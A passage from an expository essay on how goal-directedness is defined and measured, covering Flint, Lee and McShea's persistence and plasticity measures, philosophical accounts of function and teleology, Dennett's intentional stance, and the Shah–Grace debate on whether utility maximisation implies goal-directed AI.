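Flint accepts that a ball in a valley is an optimising system, although Nagel was unwilling to say this of such things. Flint treats the difference as one of degree, which he calls robustness and which depends on how many kinds of disturbance the system can absorb and how large they can be. If the system also includes a robot whose task is to get the ball to the bottom, it can cope with a barrier across the slope, because the robot lifts the ball over it. *Defining optimization* takes the same view of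 such simple systems, but notes that the field still has no accepted formal definition.

But robustness is hard to express as one number. Flint points out that the robot also makes the system more fragile in some respects, since a cut wire or a single altered bit in its code may stop it working, while few changes that small would stop a ball from rolling downhill. Whether the robot makes the system more robust overall depends on how common barriers and cut wires are, so the measure again depends on the probabilities of the disturbances.

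Flint's idea of *retargetability* is more useful for excluding the marble. A system is retargetable if a very small change would make it head for a different target just as robustly. Altering a few memory cells could make the robot carry the ball to the top of the slope, whereas no comparably small change would make the ball go there by itself. A thermostat with a dial is also retargetable. But Flint describes a tree as an intermediate case, because changing the shape of its leaves would require changing the genes in all of its cells, so retargetability seems to be common among things with goals but not required. An observer who knows that a system is retargetable knows that its target could have been different, but not necessarily what the target is.

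### Measuring persistence and plasticity

Lee and McShea measured goal-directedness in living things. They treated persistence and plasticity as separate quantities and calculated each from the paths of many individuals, or from many runs of one individual.

For persistence, one records a series of moves and counts those that bring the individual closer to the goal. If g of n moves do so, and a randomly moving individual would move closer with probability r, then

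P = (g/n − r) / (1 − r).

An individual that always moves closer to the goal has a persistence of 1, and one that does so no more often than chance has a persistence of 0. On an open line, r is one half, but walls and edges change it. For example, an individual next to an edge of a grid can move in only three directions, and a larger or smaller share of them may lead towards the goal.

Their measure of plasticity departs from the usual definition, which asks whether a system reaches the goal from different starting points. On a line or a flat surface without boundaries, even an individual that wanders at random eventually reaches any given point, so this test is too easy. Lee and McShea ask instead how much longer the path becomes when the starting point is further away. They plot the median length of the path against the starting distance, fit a straight line and take

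Q = 1 / slope.

A system that heads straight for the goal travels one extra metre for each extra metre of distance to it, so the slope is 1 and the plasticity, Q, is also 1. If each extra metre of distance adds two metres to the path, the slope is 2 and Q is 0.5.

Lee and McShea applied both measures to *Escherichia coli* bacteria in a narrow channel, using recordings from another laboratory. The concentration of an attractive chemical rose steadily from one end of the channel to the other. The bacteria swim in straight runs, turn at random, and make longer runs when the concentration is rising. Lee and McShea noted each bacterium's position every half second and divided the channel into bands so that conditions within each were roughly uniform. In most bands, about 52 per cent of the moves were towards the higher concentration, which gave a persistence of around 0.04. To measure plasticity,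 they drew an arbitrary goal line across the channel at position 300, on a scale where the concentration is highest at 0. This gave a plasticity of 0.71. Moving the line to position 100 gave 0.50.

The second subject was a person looking for a source of heat under a metal plate. He started at the centre of a 17-by-9-unit grid and moved one finger along the lines until he found the source. He did this 40 times, with the source in different places. On average he began to feel the heat about four units away. Within that distance his persistence was between 0.39 and 0.48, and beyond it, up to 12 units away, it was between 0.09 and 0.26. His plasticity was 0.18.

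His persistence was above zero even where he could not yet feel any heat. Lee and McShea explain that he tended to turn away from the edges and towards parts of the plate he had not tried, which brought him closer to the source more often than random moves would have. So a positive score for a location does not show that the subject was responding to anything there.

Lee and McShea conclude that goal-directedness comes in degrees and has at least two components, which vary partly independently. They offer no score above which a system counts as goal-directed, though they allow that someone may find one. They hope biologists will use the measures to compare related species, or one species under different conditions, and suggest that the measures could also be used to compare successive generations of floor-sweeping robots.

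The experiments give good evidence that goal-directedness comes in degrees, since the person's persistence clearly rose once he could feel the heat. They give weaker evidence that persistence and plasticity are independent. The bacteria had low persistence and high plasticity while the person had the reverse, but Lee and McShea say the two set-ups are too different for a meaningful comparison. Some of the contrast probably comes from the methods. The plasticity figures for the bacteria include only those that reached the line while the camera was following them, which leaves out many of the longest paths. The person had to follow the grid, but his starting distance was measured in a straight line. A source three squares across and four up was five units away in a straight line but at least seven steps along the grid, so even a perfect searcher would have scored below 1.

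Their thought experiment shows more clearly how persistence and plasticity can differ. In a version with invented numbers, one person takes one-metre steps that each bring him ten centimetres closer to the goal. His persistence is 1, but his path is ten times as long as necessary, so his plasticity is 0.1. Another person repeatedly takes nine one-centimetre steps back and forth at random, then a one-metre step straight towards the goal. About 55 per cent of her moves are towards the goal, so her persistence is only 0.1, but her plasticity is about 0.9.

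Lee and McShea say that anyone using the measures must already know where the goal is. When the bacteria are between positions 300 and 400, for example, a move up the gradient brings them closer to 300, 200, 100 and 0 by the same amount, so persistence in that band is 0.03 for all four. Plasticity does differ between goal lines, but it was higher for the line at 300 than for the one at 100, even though the bacteria had no more reason to stop at 300 than anywhere else in the channel.

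## Separating the goal from side effects, means and missed targets

Lee and McShea's measurements could not show which goal line, if any, the bacteria were aiming at. Observers have similar trouble with systems that miss their goals, are ready to pursue more than one, or have goals that always come with side effects. Experiments can settle some of these cases. For the rest, philosophers have looked beyond a system's current behaviour to its history or inner workings.

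### A goal the system never reaches

The example of the cat waiting at an empty mousehole comes from the philosopher Israel Scheffler, who used it in 1963 to criticise Braithwaite. Tugby explains that, on an account like Braithwaite's, we attribute a goal to behaviour because similar behaviour has reached that goal in the past, under various conditions. The philosopher Lowell Nissen called such accounts "trial and success" theories. They have no obvious way to handle behaviour that never succeeds, such as that of a machine with so little damping in its feedback that it overshoots its target every time.

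The mice that this cat or other cats have caught at other holes may indicate its goal, but a past record can mislead. Douglas Ehring imagined a bird of prey that tries to kill but regularly misses its target and only wounds, so its record wrongly suggests that it aims to wound.

Scheffler considered a version of Braithwaite's account that doesn't require the behaviour to reach its goal. Under that version, a crouching cat could be after a mouse that isn't there, but it could equally be after a bird, since crouching is consistent with both. Scheffler called this the "difficulty of multiple goals".

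A common reply is that the observer should ask what the cat *would* do if a mouse came out. The cat would pounce, and if the mouse ran, the cat would chase it. Tugby tests a definition based on this reply, under which the cat's crouching is directed at catching a mouse if and only if, were a mouse to appear, the cat would catch it by persistent means. He describes cases in which the cat would lose the goal just as the mouse appeared. Suppose the cat's owner would put down some salmon at that moment, and the cat would forget about the mouse. The definition implies that the cat is not after a mouse now, which is false. Nissen gave a similar example of someone who wants to unlock a door but would give up on seeing how intimidating the lock is. In other cases the goal survives but something outside interferes, as when strange shadows disorientate the bird of prey whenever it strikes.

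Woodfield considered a repair that doesn't work, which was to add that the cat would catch the mouse if there were no obstacles. Nobody can list every possible obstacle, and if an obstacle is anything that stops the cat from catching the mouse, the claim is true by definition.

These are serious objections to a definition, but they matter less to an observer, who does not need any single trial to be decisive. The observer can keep the owner out of the room or watch the bird on a cloudy day. If the bird kills when there are no shadows, wounding was probably not its aim. If it only ever wounds, in every condition anyone can arrange, and never strikes the wounded animal again, nothing in its behaviour seems to justify Ehring's assumption that it is trying to kill.

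### Several goals at once

Asking what the cat would do also leads us to attribute too many goals to it. Scheffler pointed out that the cat would also go after a bowl of cream if one appeared within reach. If its readiness to chase a mouse shows that it is crouching there for a mouse, its readiness to approach cream seems to show that it is crouching there for cream.

However, the cat would go after cream just as readily from the sofa, so a liking for cream does not explain why it is at the hole. An observer can test this by changing whatever might have brought it there. If the cat loses interest after someone scrubs away the smell of mice, but keeps coming back when there has been no cream in the house for a month, a mouse is more likely to be its goal.

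This works only when the candidate goals would lead to different behaviour. A cat hunting a mouse and a cat hunting any small animal would crouch at the same hole in the same way. Releasing a vole would help a little, but a cat that pounces on it may have been waiting for a mouse and switched to the vole, as it would have switched to cream.

*'Obsessed with goals'* (2007), a paper on how people interpret one another's actions, describes inferring a goal from an action as an inverse problem, which an observer can solve only by making further assumptions. The argument about the sofa assumes that a cat goes where it is likely to find what it is after. This is reasonable for most cats, but it would be wrong for one that once found cream beside the mousehole and still goes there hoping for more.

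### Outcomes that occur together

Every heartbeat moves blood and makes a sound. A method based only on how reliably a system produces an outcome will rate the two equally as goals, though nobody thinks that a body keeps its heart beating to make the sound.

Voltaire ridiculed the claim that the tides exist so that ships can enter port more easily. He proposed that a thing's true end must be an effect it has at all times and in all places. Ships have not existed at all times and on all seas, so the tides are not for ships. Turner, in *Cause, the Persistence of Teleology, and the Origins of the Philosophy of Social Science*, objects that this test does not identify which of a thing's constant effects is its end. All human beings breathe out carbon dioxide, but they do not exist for that purpose. Similarly, both the heart's sound and its pumping would pass Voltaire's test.

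In practice, the heart's effect on circulation is easy to separate from the sound it makes. When someone loses blood and the pressure in the arteries falls, the heart beats faster, which partly makes up for the loss. Padding the chest so that nobody can hear the heart causes no such compensation. Nagel's conditions therefore correctly identify circulation as the goal once the experimenter has changed one outcome without the other.

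### Stages on the way

Suppose a rat in a maze reaches the last junction on 98 runs out of 100, reaches the box beyond it on 95, and eats the food in the box on 90. The rat has to pass the junction to eat, so it must reach the junction at least as often as it eats. The same is true of any stage that a system has to pass through to reach its goal. An observer who identifies the goal only by how reliably the system reaches each outcome will therefore never favour the goal over a necessary means to it.

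A system's goal is not necessarily the state it spends the most time in. A cat may crouch at a mouse hole for an hour and then eat the mouse in a minute. A system can also get stuck in a sink state, such as having a flat battery.

Offering the later stage without the earlier one is more useful. If the experimenter puts the food at the entrance to the maze, and the rat eats it there and does not go to the box, then going to the box was probably only a means of getting the food. If the rat eats and then goes to the box anyway, it has some other reason for going.

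Eating may itself be a means to nourishment, and nourishment a means to staying alive. Turner describes how natural law thinkers, who held that everything has a purpose in its nature, arranged such ends in a hierarchy in which each end served a higher one, up to the purposes of God. An observer who does not share their beliefs has no equally clear point at which to stop looking for a further end.

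### Testing a rat in a maze

A rat that has learned to run through a maze to a box of food will swim to the box from the entrance if an experimenter floods the maze. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990) reports this observation from Sommerhoff. Swimming takes different movements from running, so the rat's goal was not to perform a particular series of movements. Sommerhoff concluded that a list of an animal's "responses" in experiments is really a list of its goals.

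The flood separates the goal from the movements, but several candidates are left. The rat may be trying to reach the north corner, the box that stands there, or the food, which have all been in the same place in every run so far. Suppose the experimenter drains the maze and rearranges it so that, from the last junction, one path leads to the now bare north corner, another to the empty box in the south, and a third to a dish of the usual food in the west. The rat should go north if it is after the corner, south if it is after the box, and west if it is after the food.

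The rat also has to be able to tell which path leads to what. If it can neither see nor smell the dish, it will probably go north, where it has always found food, even if food is all it wants. The simpler experiment of emptying the box and leaving everything else in place has the same problem. On the first run, the rat goes to the box because it doesn't know that the food has gone. By the tenth, it may have given up. This suggests that it was after the food, but repeatedly finding the box empty may also have changed its goal.

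A better method, which psychologists call *outcome devaluation*, is to put the rat off the food while it is outside the maze. The experimenter feeds the rat the same food in its cage, then gives it a drug that makes it ill. A second rat becomes just as ill after eating something else. Both then run in the original maze with the box empty. If the first rat is slower to go to the box than the second, the food was at least part of what it was running for. Neither rat has learned anything new about the maze, so disappointment cannot explain the difference. If both run equally fast, the first rat may be running from habit, or the corner or the box may attract it for some other reason.

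Suppose the tests suggest that the rat's goal is food. Food has a taste, fills the stomach and nourishes the body. The experimenter can separate these effects as well, by offering the rat a choice between sweet food with no nourishment and nourishing food with no taste. If the rat chooses the sweet food, its goal seems to be the taste.

*Mistakes in action*, a 2025 paper on goal-directedness in biology, argues that what starts and stops an action is a marker for the goal, not the goal itself. If a rat's goal in eating is to supply its tissues with nutrients, it has to stop eating before most of them arrive, so something that usually goes with enough food, such as a full stomach, has to end the meal. An experimenter who filled the rat's stomach with something useless would stop it eating, and might wrongly conclude that its goal was a full stomach.

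Longer experiments can sometimes show that something besides taste and fullness affects how much the rat eats. Suppose the experimenter dilutes the food so that each mouthful contains half the nourishment, and over the next few weeks the rat comes to eat twice as much. Fullness cannot explain this, because the rat now eats well past its old limit. Some slower process is compensating for the lost nourishment, even if taste and fullness control each meal. Someone who watched single meals and someone who watched whole months could then report different goals, each with good evidence.

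### Outcomes that no experiment can separate

All these tests require producing one outcome without the other. That is impossible when the two candidate goals are the same state described differently, such as a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit.

A law of nature can also tie two different outcomes together. Suppose a machine fills jars with sand until each contains a kilogram. Physicists distinguish inertial mass, which is how strongly a thing resists a push, from gravitational mass, which is how strongly gravity acts on it. However precisely they have measured, they have never found a difference between the two amounts. So nobody can give the machine a jar with a kilogram of one and less of the other, and no trial can show which one it is aiming for.

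If the observer opened the machine, they might find a balance, which compares the pull of gravity on the jar with the pull on a standard weight, or a spring, which shakes the jar so that the machine can measure how sluggishly it moves. Only the spring would work in orbit. But a machine with a balance would get both masses wrong there by the same amount, so the observer could learn from its failure which marker it uses, but not which of the two outcomes is its goal.

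For most purposes this does not matter, because both hypotheses predict the same jars. It does matter to someone who thinks the machine must have exactly one of these goals, because they will need something other than behaviour to determine which one it has.

### Behaviour that occurs because of its result

Charles Taylor, in 1964, and Larry Wright, in 1976, proposed that the answer lies in why the behaviour occurs. Koons, in *Teleology as Higher-Order Causation*, states their shared definition. A state or piece of behaviour B occurs for the sake of G if and only if

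1. B tends to bring about G, and
2. B occurs *because* it tends to bring about G.

Taylor emphasised that teleological explanations are asymmetric. They single out one result and imply that it will come about unless something prevents it. Under the law of inertia, by contrast, a body continues as it is and has no privileged destination.

The second clause of the definition rules out side effects as goals. The heart beats because its beating moves blood, and its sound plays no part in explaining why it beats. The clause also rules out cream as the goal of a cat crouching at a mousehole, since a tendency to produce cream is not why cats crouch there. It also puts means and ends in order. The rat goes to the box because going there leads to eating, so going to the box is the means and eating is the end it serves. But the definition does not determine which link in the chain is the last.

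The cat at the empty hole is a harder case, because crouching there does not tend to produce a mouse. The first clause therefore has to be about crouching at mouseholes in general. Even then, Ehring's bird fails the test, because its way of attacking does not tend to kill.

The main problem is that it is unclear how a tendency can cause anything. Ruth Millikan objected that Wright never explains how a truth about what B does now could cause B to be there now. She would replace the second clause with the claim that B occurs because *past* instances of B brought about G. Koons replies that the tendency of things like B to produce G is a timeless fact about how the world works, and that such facts can be part of causal explanations. He may be right, but a timeless fact alone would not make the rat in the maze run to the box. Something has to connect the fact to the rat, most obviously its earlier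 runs.

The definition also covers too much. Koons mentions ice in the crack of a rock, which keeps the crack open and remains there because the crack is open. By the definition, the ice is there for the sake of keeping the crack open. Similarly, fast water in a channel prevents silt from settling, and it flows fast because there is no silt. In Alvin Plantinga's counterexample, a brutal regime hates a minority and spreads a gene through it because the gene makes sight poor and painful. The gene is there because it damages people's sight, but it would be odd to say that damaging sight is its function.

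Woodfield would add that the result must contribute to the organism's welfare, a requirement close to Bedau's. This excludes the ice, the water and the gene. Koons prefers two other conditions. The trait's effect must belong to a system of effects that mostly support one another, and this mutual support must help to explain why things of that kind exist. These conditions exclude the same examples without making welfare basic to the definition. But to apply them to one trait, an observer would need to know a good deal about the others.

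### Selection history

Millikan's own account refers explicitly to the past. Roughly, the function of a trait is whatever it did that helped the organism's ancestors to survive and reproduce. Hearts helped by pumping blood, and their sound made no difference. Cats' ancestors lived partly on what they caught by lying in wait, so a cat waiting at a hole has a goal even if it never catches anything. If the ancestors of Ehring's bird lived by killing, then on this account the bird is malfunctioning. Taylor and Wright's definition had no way to connect the bird with killing.

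Selection can separate outcomes that have nearly always occurred together, because only some of them caused the behaviour to be selected. If all the mice that cats' ancestors ate were both grey and nourishing, only the nourishment kept the cats alive. But selection doesn't separate means from ends. Crouching led to catching, catching to eating, eating to survival and survival to kittens, and every one of these contributed to the cats' reproduction. If the last link is the goal, every cat has the same goal in everything it does, which is not the goal that an observer watching a cat at a mousehole is trying to identify.

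Koons lists several further problems. A new trait has no function when it first appears, since it has not yet helped anyone to reproduce. An inventor's new widget has no function either, even if it works as planned, until its success leads to copies. A trait can also never lose a function once it has one, so the sightless eyes of cave fish are still for seeing. Some philosophers avoid these results by defining functions by what a trait is likely to contribute to survival from now on, but they can then no longer use the past record that identified the bird's goal.

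Goals that an animal acquires in its own lifetime are another difficulty. No ancestor of the rat looked for a box in a laboratory maze. One can say that the rat's own learning selected the behaviour, because only running to the box led to food. But an observer who arrives after the training will not see that history in the rat's behaviour.

### An inner representation of the goal

To find out what a person is trying to do, we ordinarily ask what they want. Woodfield took this as the central case. On his view, to have a goal is to want something, and wanting involves an inner state that represents what one wants. Things without desires have goals only in an extended sense, if they have sufficiently similar inner states. Tugby notes that others have explored the stronger idea that every goal-directed system contains a representation of its goal.

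Appealing to what a system internally represents is the most complete answer to the four difficulties. The cat is after a mouse because its inner state represents a mouse, even if the hole is empty and the cat would also enjoy cream. Ehring's bird can represent a kill it never makes. A person who wants to lose weight may know that she will also need smaller clothes without that being her aim. She can also treat the gym as a means and her health as an end, even if she gets to the gym more reliably than she gets healthy.

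Representation might even separate outcomes that no experiment can. An engineer who wanted jars with a certain inertial mass could have built the sand machine without thinking about gravity. But that would be a fact about the engineer's intention, and the machine might contain nothing that corresponded to it.

Tugby finds it hard to see how simple systems can literally represent anything. The position of a thermostat's dial is perhaps the best candidate, but when Bedau's slipped dial reads 20 and the room settles at 26, it is unclear which temperature the dial represents. If it represents 20 because its job is to represent what is printed on it, then its job determines what it represents, when the representation was supposed to determine the goal. The problem extends beyond thermostats because, as Koons explains, many philosophers hope to use functions to explain how inner states can represent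 things, and in particular misrepresent them. Anyone who adopts such a theory cannot also explain all functions and goals by representations.

### Self-maintenance

The last account explains function by how an organism maintains itself. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* (2025), start from the fact that a living body continually produces and repairs its own parts. On their view, a part has a function because the rest of the body depends on what the part does. The liver, lungs and veins cannot last unless the heart pumps blood at a suitable rate, but none of them depends on the sound it makes. The account thus separates pumping from its side effect without appealing to evolution, so it also applies to the first heart that ever beat.

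Barandiaran and Rama apply the same idea to behaviour. A habit partly maintains itself, because each repetition strengthens the nerves and muscles that produce it. They say a single habit is more like a parasite than a subject with aims of its own. But an animal has a network of habits and skills that depend on one another, and any action can help or harm the network. Goals are temporary constraints that organise behaviour within this network.

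On one account, goal-directed behaviour has three minimal requirements. The animal must begin an action in relation to a goal. While acting, it must compensate for disturbances or try other ways of reaching the goal. Finally, the action must end appropriately: the animal registers success and moves on, keeps trying because the goal is still unmet, or gives up in a coherent way.

The third requirement allows for failure. A cat that waits, shifts to a better position and eventually leaves can meet it without ever seeing a mouse. Barandiaran and Rama's main example of error comes from developmental psychology. After finding a toy at place A several times, an infant watches someone hide it at place B but still reaches for A. They argue that the infant's behaviour is goal-directed and that the mistake comes from poor coordination among its goals and skills.

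Their account also orders means and ends. Particular movements serve particular goals, and the chain ends with what those goals serve, the maintenance of the whole network. The account is less helpful for distinguishing between goals that are equally good for the animal. Catching a mouse and catching a vole would maintain a cat about equally well, and the cat would stop waiting in the same way after either.

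This account excludes some familiar examples of goal-directedness. Excluding Bedau's whirlpool is not a problem, but animals whose goals destroy them are a harder case. A honeybee that stings a person usually dies, so stinging does not maintain the bee, although it may help to maintain the colony. A heat-seeking missile pursues an aircraft, corrects its course and ends by exploding. However well it does this, none of its parts depends on hitting the aircraft for its own upkeep, so on this account the missile has no goal of its own.

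## Whether a goal is a fact about the system or a description by the observer

An engineer watching a heat-seeking missile will say its goal is to hit the aircraft. Barandiaran and Rama's account implies that the missile has no goal of its own. Both views predict the same flight, so they differ either about a fact the flight does not reveal or only about how to describe the missile.

If two observers attribute different goals to the same system but make the same predictions, is one of them wrong? The question is easy to answer if their predictions agree only in the conditions that have come up so far. Suppose one observer thinks a rat is running to the north corner and the other thinks it is running to the food. They will agree until an experimenter moves the food, and almost everyone accepts that the next run could then show one of them to be mistaken.

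The question is harder when two descriptions of a system's goal make the same predictions in every condition that could arise. For example, no trial can show whether a machine that fills jars with sand is aiming at a kilogram of inertial mass or a kilogram of gravitational mass. A *realist* about goals thinks that the machine's goal does not depend on how anyone describes it, so an observer could be wrong about the goal and have no way to find out. The machine might also have both goals, in which case an observer who attributed either one to it would be right. Someone who thinks that goals are descriptions will say that an observer cannot be wrong in choosing between two goals that give the same predictions.

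### Goals as dispositions

Tugby argues for realism by comparing goals with *dispositions*, properties tied to a particular outcome, as solubility is to dissolving and fragility is to breaking. A sugar lump that never leaves a sealed tin is soluble even though it never dissolves.

Defining a soluble thing as one that would dissolve if put in water fails because a thing can have a disposition that it would lose when tested. The philosopher C. B. Martin showed this in 1994 with the example of a live wire attached to a device, the "electro-fink", that cuts the power the instant a conductor touches the wire. The wire is live now, but touching it would produce no current. Similarly, a cat can be disposed to chase mice but might never chase one because its owner would bring out salmon just as a mouse appeared.

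David Lewis tried to repair the definition by adding that the wire must keep, for long enough, the internal property that makes it live. This deals with the electro-fink, which works by removing that property. But Alexander Bird pointed out that boron rods can prevent a chain reaction in a pile of uranium by absorbing radiation, without changing the uranium's own properties, so the uranium is still disposed to react. The strange shadows that put the bird of prey off its aim can work in the same way. Lewis himself described a case with the opposite fault. A styrofoam dish is not fragile, but it would break if struck, because a bystander who hates the noise would tear it apart. Tugby compares this with the cat that would go after cream, and in both cases the definition attributes something that isn't there.

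From the 1990s onwards, examples like these led many philosophers to reverse the explanation and say that the sugar would dissolve in water because it is soluble. They regard dispositions, or *powers*, as real properties. Tugby suggests treating goals the same way, so that the cat would chase a mouse in most circumstances because it has a real property of being directed at catching one. This property may itself be a power that only complex systems have, and that they can exercise from many starting points and despite obstacles.

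The view handles goals that are blocked or never reached well, because a power is a power *for* a certain outcome whether or not the outcome occurs. Uranium keeps its power to react while the rods are in place, the cat keeps its power to catch mice at an empty hole, and the bird keeps its power to kill even if shadows spoil every strike. Tugby admits that the view is less clear about goals that nothing could reach. For centuries, people tried to find a way to divide any angle into three equal parts with only a ruler and compass. They certainly had the goal, but it is odd to say that they had a power to achieve it, since it is impossible.

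Philosophers disagree about what makes a power directed at one outcome rather than another. Some compare a power to a thought, since a power can be directed at an outcome that never occurs, just as a thought can be about a unicorn although there are none. Others say that this directedness is a relation between two properties, such as solubility and dissolving. Nick Kroll treats directedness at an end as basic and defines dispositions in terms of it. On all three views, a system's goal does not depend on its observers.

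None of them helps an observer identify the goal, however. The crouching cat has the power to catch mice and the power to lap cream, so a realist has to add that it is exercising only the first. The evidence for this is the same as before, such as whether the cat loses interest when someone scrubs away the smell of mice. A realist also has to say which powers count as goal-directed. If a little plasticity and persistence were enough, the marble would be aiming at the bottom of its bowl. Tugby notes that most or even all powers may qualify by that standard.

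### Fact, projection or useful fiction

Okasha considers whether statements about goals in biology report objective facts or whether people are projecting goals onto living things. Such projection could be a bias that biologists should get rid of, or a fiction worth keeping because it is useful. He reaches a different verdict in each of three areas of biology.

One is the old debate, in which Nagel took part, about processes ranging from temperature regulation to migration. Nagel and his opponent Mayr assumed that all these processes form a *natural kind*, a class whose members have something important in common besides our habit of grouping them together. Okasha doubts this. Knowing how a tadpole turns into a frog doesn't help a biologist understand how a salmon finds the stream where it hatched. Psychological experiments also suggest that people are inclined from a young age to see purposes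 where there are none, so the processes may be alike only in reminding us of someone pursuing a goal. He concludes that goal-directedness is an objective feature of these processes only if they share an internal mechanism. He thinks the best candidate is an inner state, not necessarily a conscious thought, that represents the end state and helps to bring it about. But including the tadpole would mean saying that its genes represent a frog, which is controversial.

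Researchers who study animal minds ask more narrowly whether an animal's behaviour comes from something like beliefs and desires. Okasha thinks that goals in this sense are probably real in some species. Scrub jays, for example, put off hiding food while other birds are watching. A piping plover that sees a predator near its young pretends to have a broken wing, and adjusts the performance to the predator's position. But experiments have shown that the hunting spider *Portia* takes detours to its prey by following a simple rule about which way to turn, based on the horizontal lines in its view. To an observer, it seems to scan the ground and plan the route, even when the route takes the prey out of its sight. Attributing a plan to the spider would be a mistake, and would make the rule harder to discover. Okasha does not expect anyone to find a behavioural test that separates the jays from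 the spider without some judgement.

The third area is evolutionary biology, where a biologist may say that female rats kill malformed pups because they don't want to waste resources on them, without believing that the rats think this. Okasha regards this as a fiction that is useful because an organism resembles an agent whose actions all serve one goal. Most of its traits evolved because they contribute to a single end, its survival and reproduction. The fiction fails when an organism's traits or behaviour don't share that end. An ant infected with a certain liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps its jaws to the tip. A sheep may then eat it, which is what the fluke needs to complete its life cycle. Someone who assumed that everything the ant does serves its own survival would not understand this behaviour.

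### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett made predictive usefulness the test of whether something has a goal. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he describes three ways to predict what a system will do. An observer can apply the laws of physics to its parts, assume that it will work as designed (as people do when they set an alarm clock), or adopt the *intentional stance*, which means treating it as a rational agent. In the third case, the observer works out what the system ought to believe and want in its situation, then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. For Dennett, a system whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and in detail this way really does have beliefs and goals.

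The method can account for the cat at the empty hole. A cat that wants to eat a mouse and believes one may come out should stay where it is and prick up its ears at a scratching sound, whether or not there is a mouse. But the observer has to attribute beliefs as well as goals, and can change one to suit the other. A cat that wants cream would also crouch there if it believed that cream comes out of mouseholes. Dennett limits this freedom by asking what the cat ought to believe given its experience. Most cats have no reason to expect cream from a hole in the wall, but a cat that once found some there might.

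As Dennett suggests, we could also treat the lectern in a lecture hall as an agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but we knew that already, so we have no more reason to attribute a goal to the lectern than to Yudkowsky's coin that always lands heads.

If a system has a goal only when an observer needs that goal to predict its behaviour, goals seem to be subjective. A chess computer would have the goal of winning for an ordinary opponent but not for someone who could calculate its every move from its circuits. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone, and he thinks they would still be missing something objective. When a stockbroker phones in an order for shares, the Martians can predict each movement of her fingers and vocal cords. But she could have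 placed the order with countless other movements, and the effect on the market would have been the same. Anyone who doesn't see this misses a pattern in human behaviour that exists whether or not they see it.

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett says that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than listing them item by item, even if nobody ever finds that description.

Suppose a room's temperature is recorded on 1,000 mornings, with 32 possible values. Each value takes five bits to write down, so the full list takes 5,000. The room was at exactly 20 degrees on 880 mornings and at 19 or 21 on the other 120. An observer who thinks the goal is 20 can use one bit each morning to record whether the room was at 20, and five more for each exception, for a total of 1,600 bits. An observer who thinks the goal is anything from 19 to 21 only has to record which of the three values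 occurred, which takes log₂ 3 bits each morning, or about 1,585 in total. Stating either rule takes a few more bits, but both descriptions are still much shorter than the full list, so both observers have found a real pattern.

They could combine their methods, using one bit each morning and one more for each exception, and shorten the record to 1,120 bits. But this record fits a device that aims at 20 degrees and sometimes misses by one just as well as it fits a device that aims at the whole range and usually lands in the middle.

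Dennett accepts this sort of result. He says that two observers could rely on different patterns in someone's behaviour, and even make different predictions, with no deeper fact to settle which of them has found what the person really believes. So neither of our two observers has to be wrong, but an observer who supposed that the room was aiming at 25 degrees would be, because that would not shorten the record at all. The system's behaviour rules out most candidate goals, whatever the observer wishes, even if it doesn't always leave exactly one. This is enough to answer the charge that Dennett lets us attribute whatever goals we like.

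Dennett also denies that there is a sharp line between having a goal and behaving as if one had it. Okasha thinks Dennett may well be right, although the view is out of fashion among philosophers. If Dennett is wrong, then by definition no experiment on behaviour could distinguish a real goal from a perfect imitation of one.

### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

Researchers have used Dennett's idea to build numerical measures for AI agents. These measures usually represent a goal by a *utility function*, which gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. A cat's utility function, for example, might give 1 to catching a mouse and 0 to everything else. An agent maximises expected utility if it always chooses the action whose possible outcomes have the highest average utility, weighted by their probabilities.

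Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* shows that any system's behaviour maximises some utility function. A policy is a rule that determines which action a system takes after each possible history of events. For any policy, let U(h, a) be 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 if it does not. Over 100 steps, a system that follows the policy scores 100, and one that departs from it even once scores at most 99. The system that follows the policy therefore maximises U, even if it is a robot that only twitches. Testing it in new conditions cannot rule out U, because U covers every possible history.

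Shah was responding to people who had concluded from *coherence arguments* that a highly intelligent AI must be goal-directed. These arguments show that if an agent does not maximise expected utility, some other strategy beats the one it is following. For example, suppose someone will pay a penny to swap a banana for an apple, another to swap the apple for a cherry, and another to swap the cherry for a banana. After three trades they are back to a banana and three pennies poorer. Shah replies that an agent can maximise expected utility without being goal-directed, as the twitching robot does. He leaves open whether people will build goal-directed AI for other reasons.

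For any behaviour, one can construct a utility function that the behaviour maximises. If having a goal only meant maximising some utility function, every system would have a goal, and its behaviour would never show that it had one goal rather than another.

One reply is to restrict which functions count as goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Shah and describes goal-directed behaviour as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. If we take this to mean that utility may depend only on the state of the world, and not on the actions or events that led to it, then Shah's function is not allowed and some behaviour no longer counts as pursuing a goal. For example, suppose a robot keeps circling through three rooms, although it could stay in any of them. If each room has a fixed utility, circling earns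 the average of the three, which is never more than the robot would get by staying in the best room, so no function of this kind makes circling better than every alternative.

The restriction excludes goals that concern a sequence of events, so it wrongly excludes a night watchman who goes round in circles to visit every room. It also fails to exclude a stone, which maximises the function that gives 1 to the place where it is lying. Requiring that the system could have moved would exclude the stone, but not a robot with working motors that is programmed never to use them.

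Another reply is to penalise complicated explanations. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* proposes that a system is goal-directed if the most efficient way to predict it is to treat it as maximising a utility function. A very short program that prints "twitch" repeatedly predicts the twitching robot. A program that modelled the world, worked out the consequences of every possible twitch and chose the best according to Shah's function would be much longer and no more accurate. By this test, the robot has no goal, but a chess program has one, at least for someone who finds it easier to ask which move would win than to work through its code by hand.

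"Efficient" can refer to the effort a prediction takes or to the length of the program that makes it. Effort depends on the observer. In a reply to the comment, Shah objects that many people without technical knowledge predict their laptop best by supposing that it wants something, and that these people needn't worry that their laptop will take over the world. This is a good objection to using the test to measure danger, which was Shah's concern. It is a weaker objection to using the test to attribute goals, because a system can have goals without being dangerous, as a mouse can.

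The length of the shortest program that predicts a system depends less on the observer. It varies with the programming language the observer chooses, but adding a translator of fixed length lets a machine that uses one language run any program written in another. The shortest lengths in two languages therefore differ by at most a fixed number of bits.

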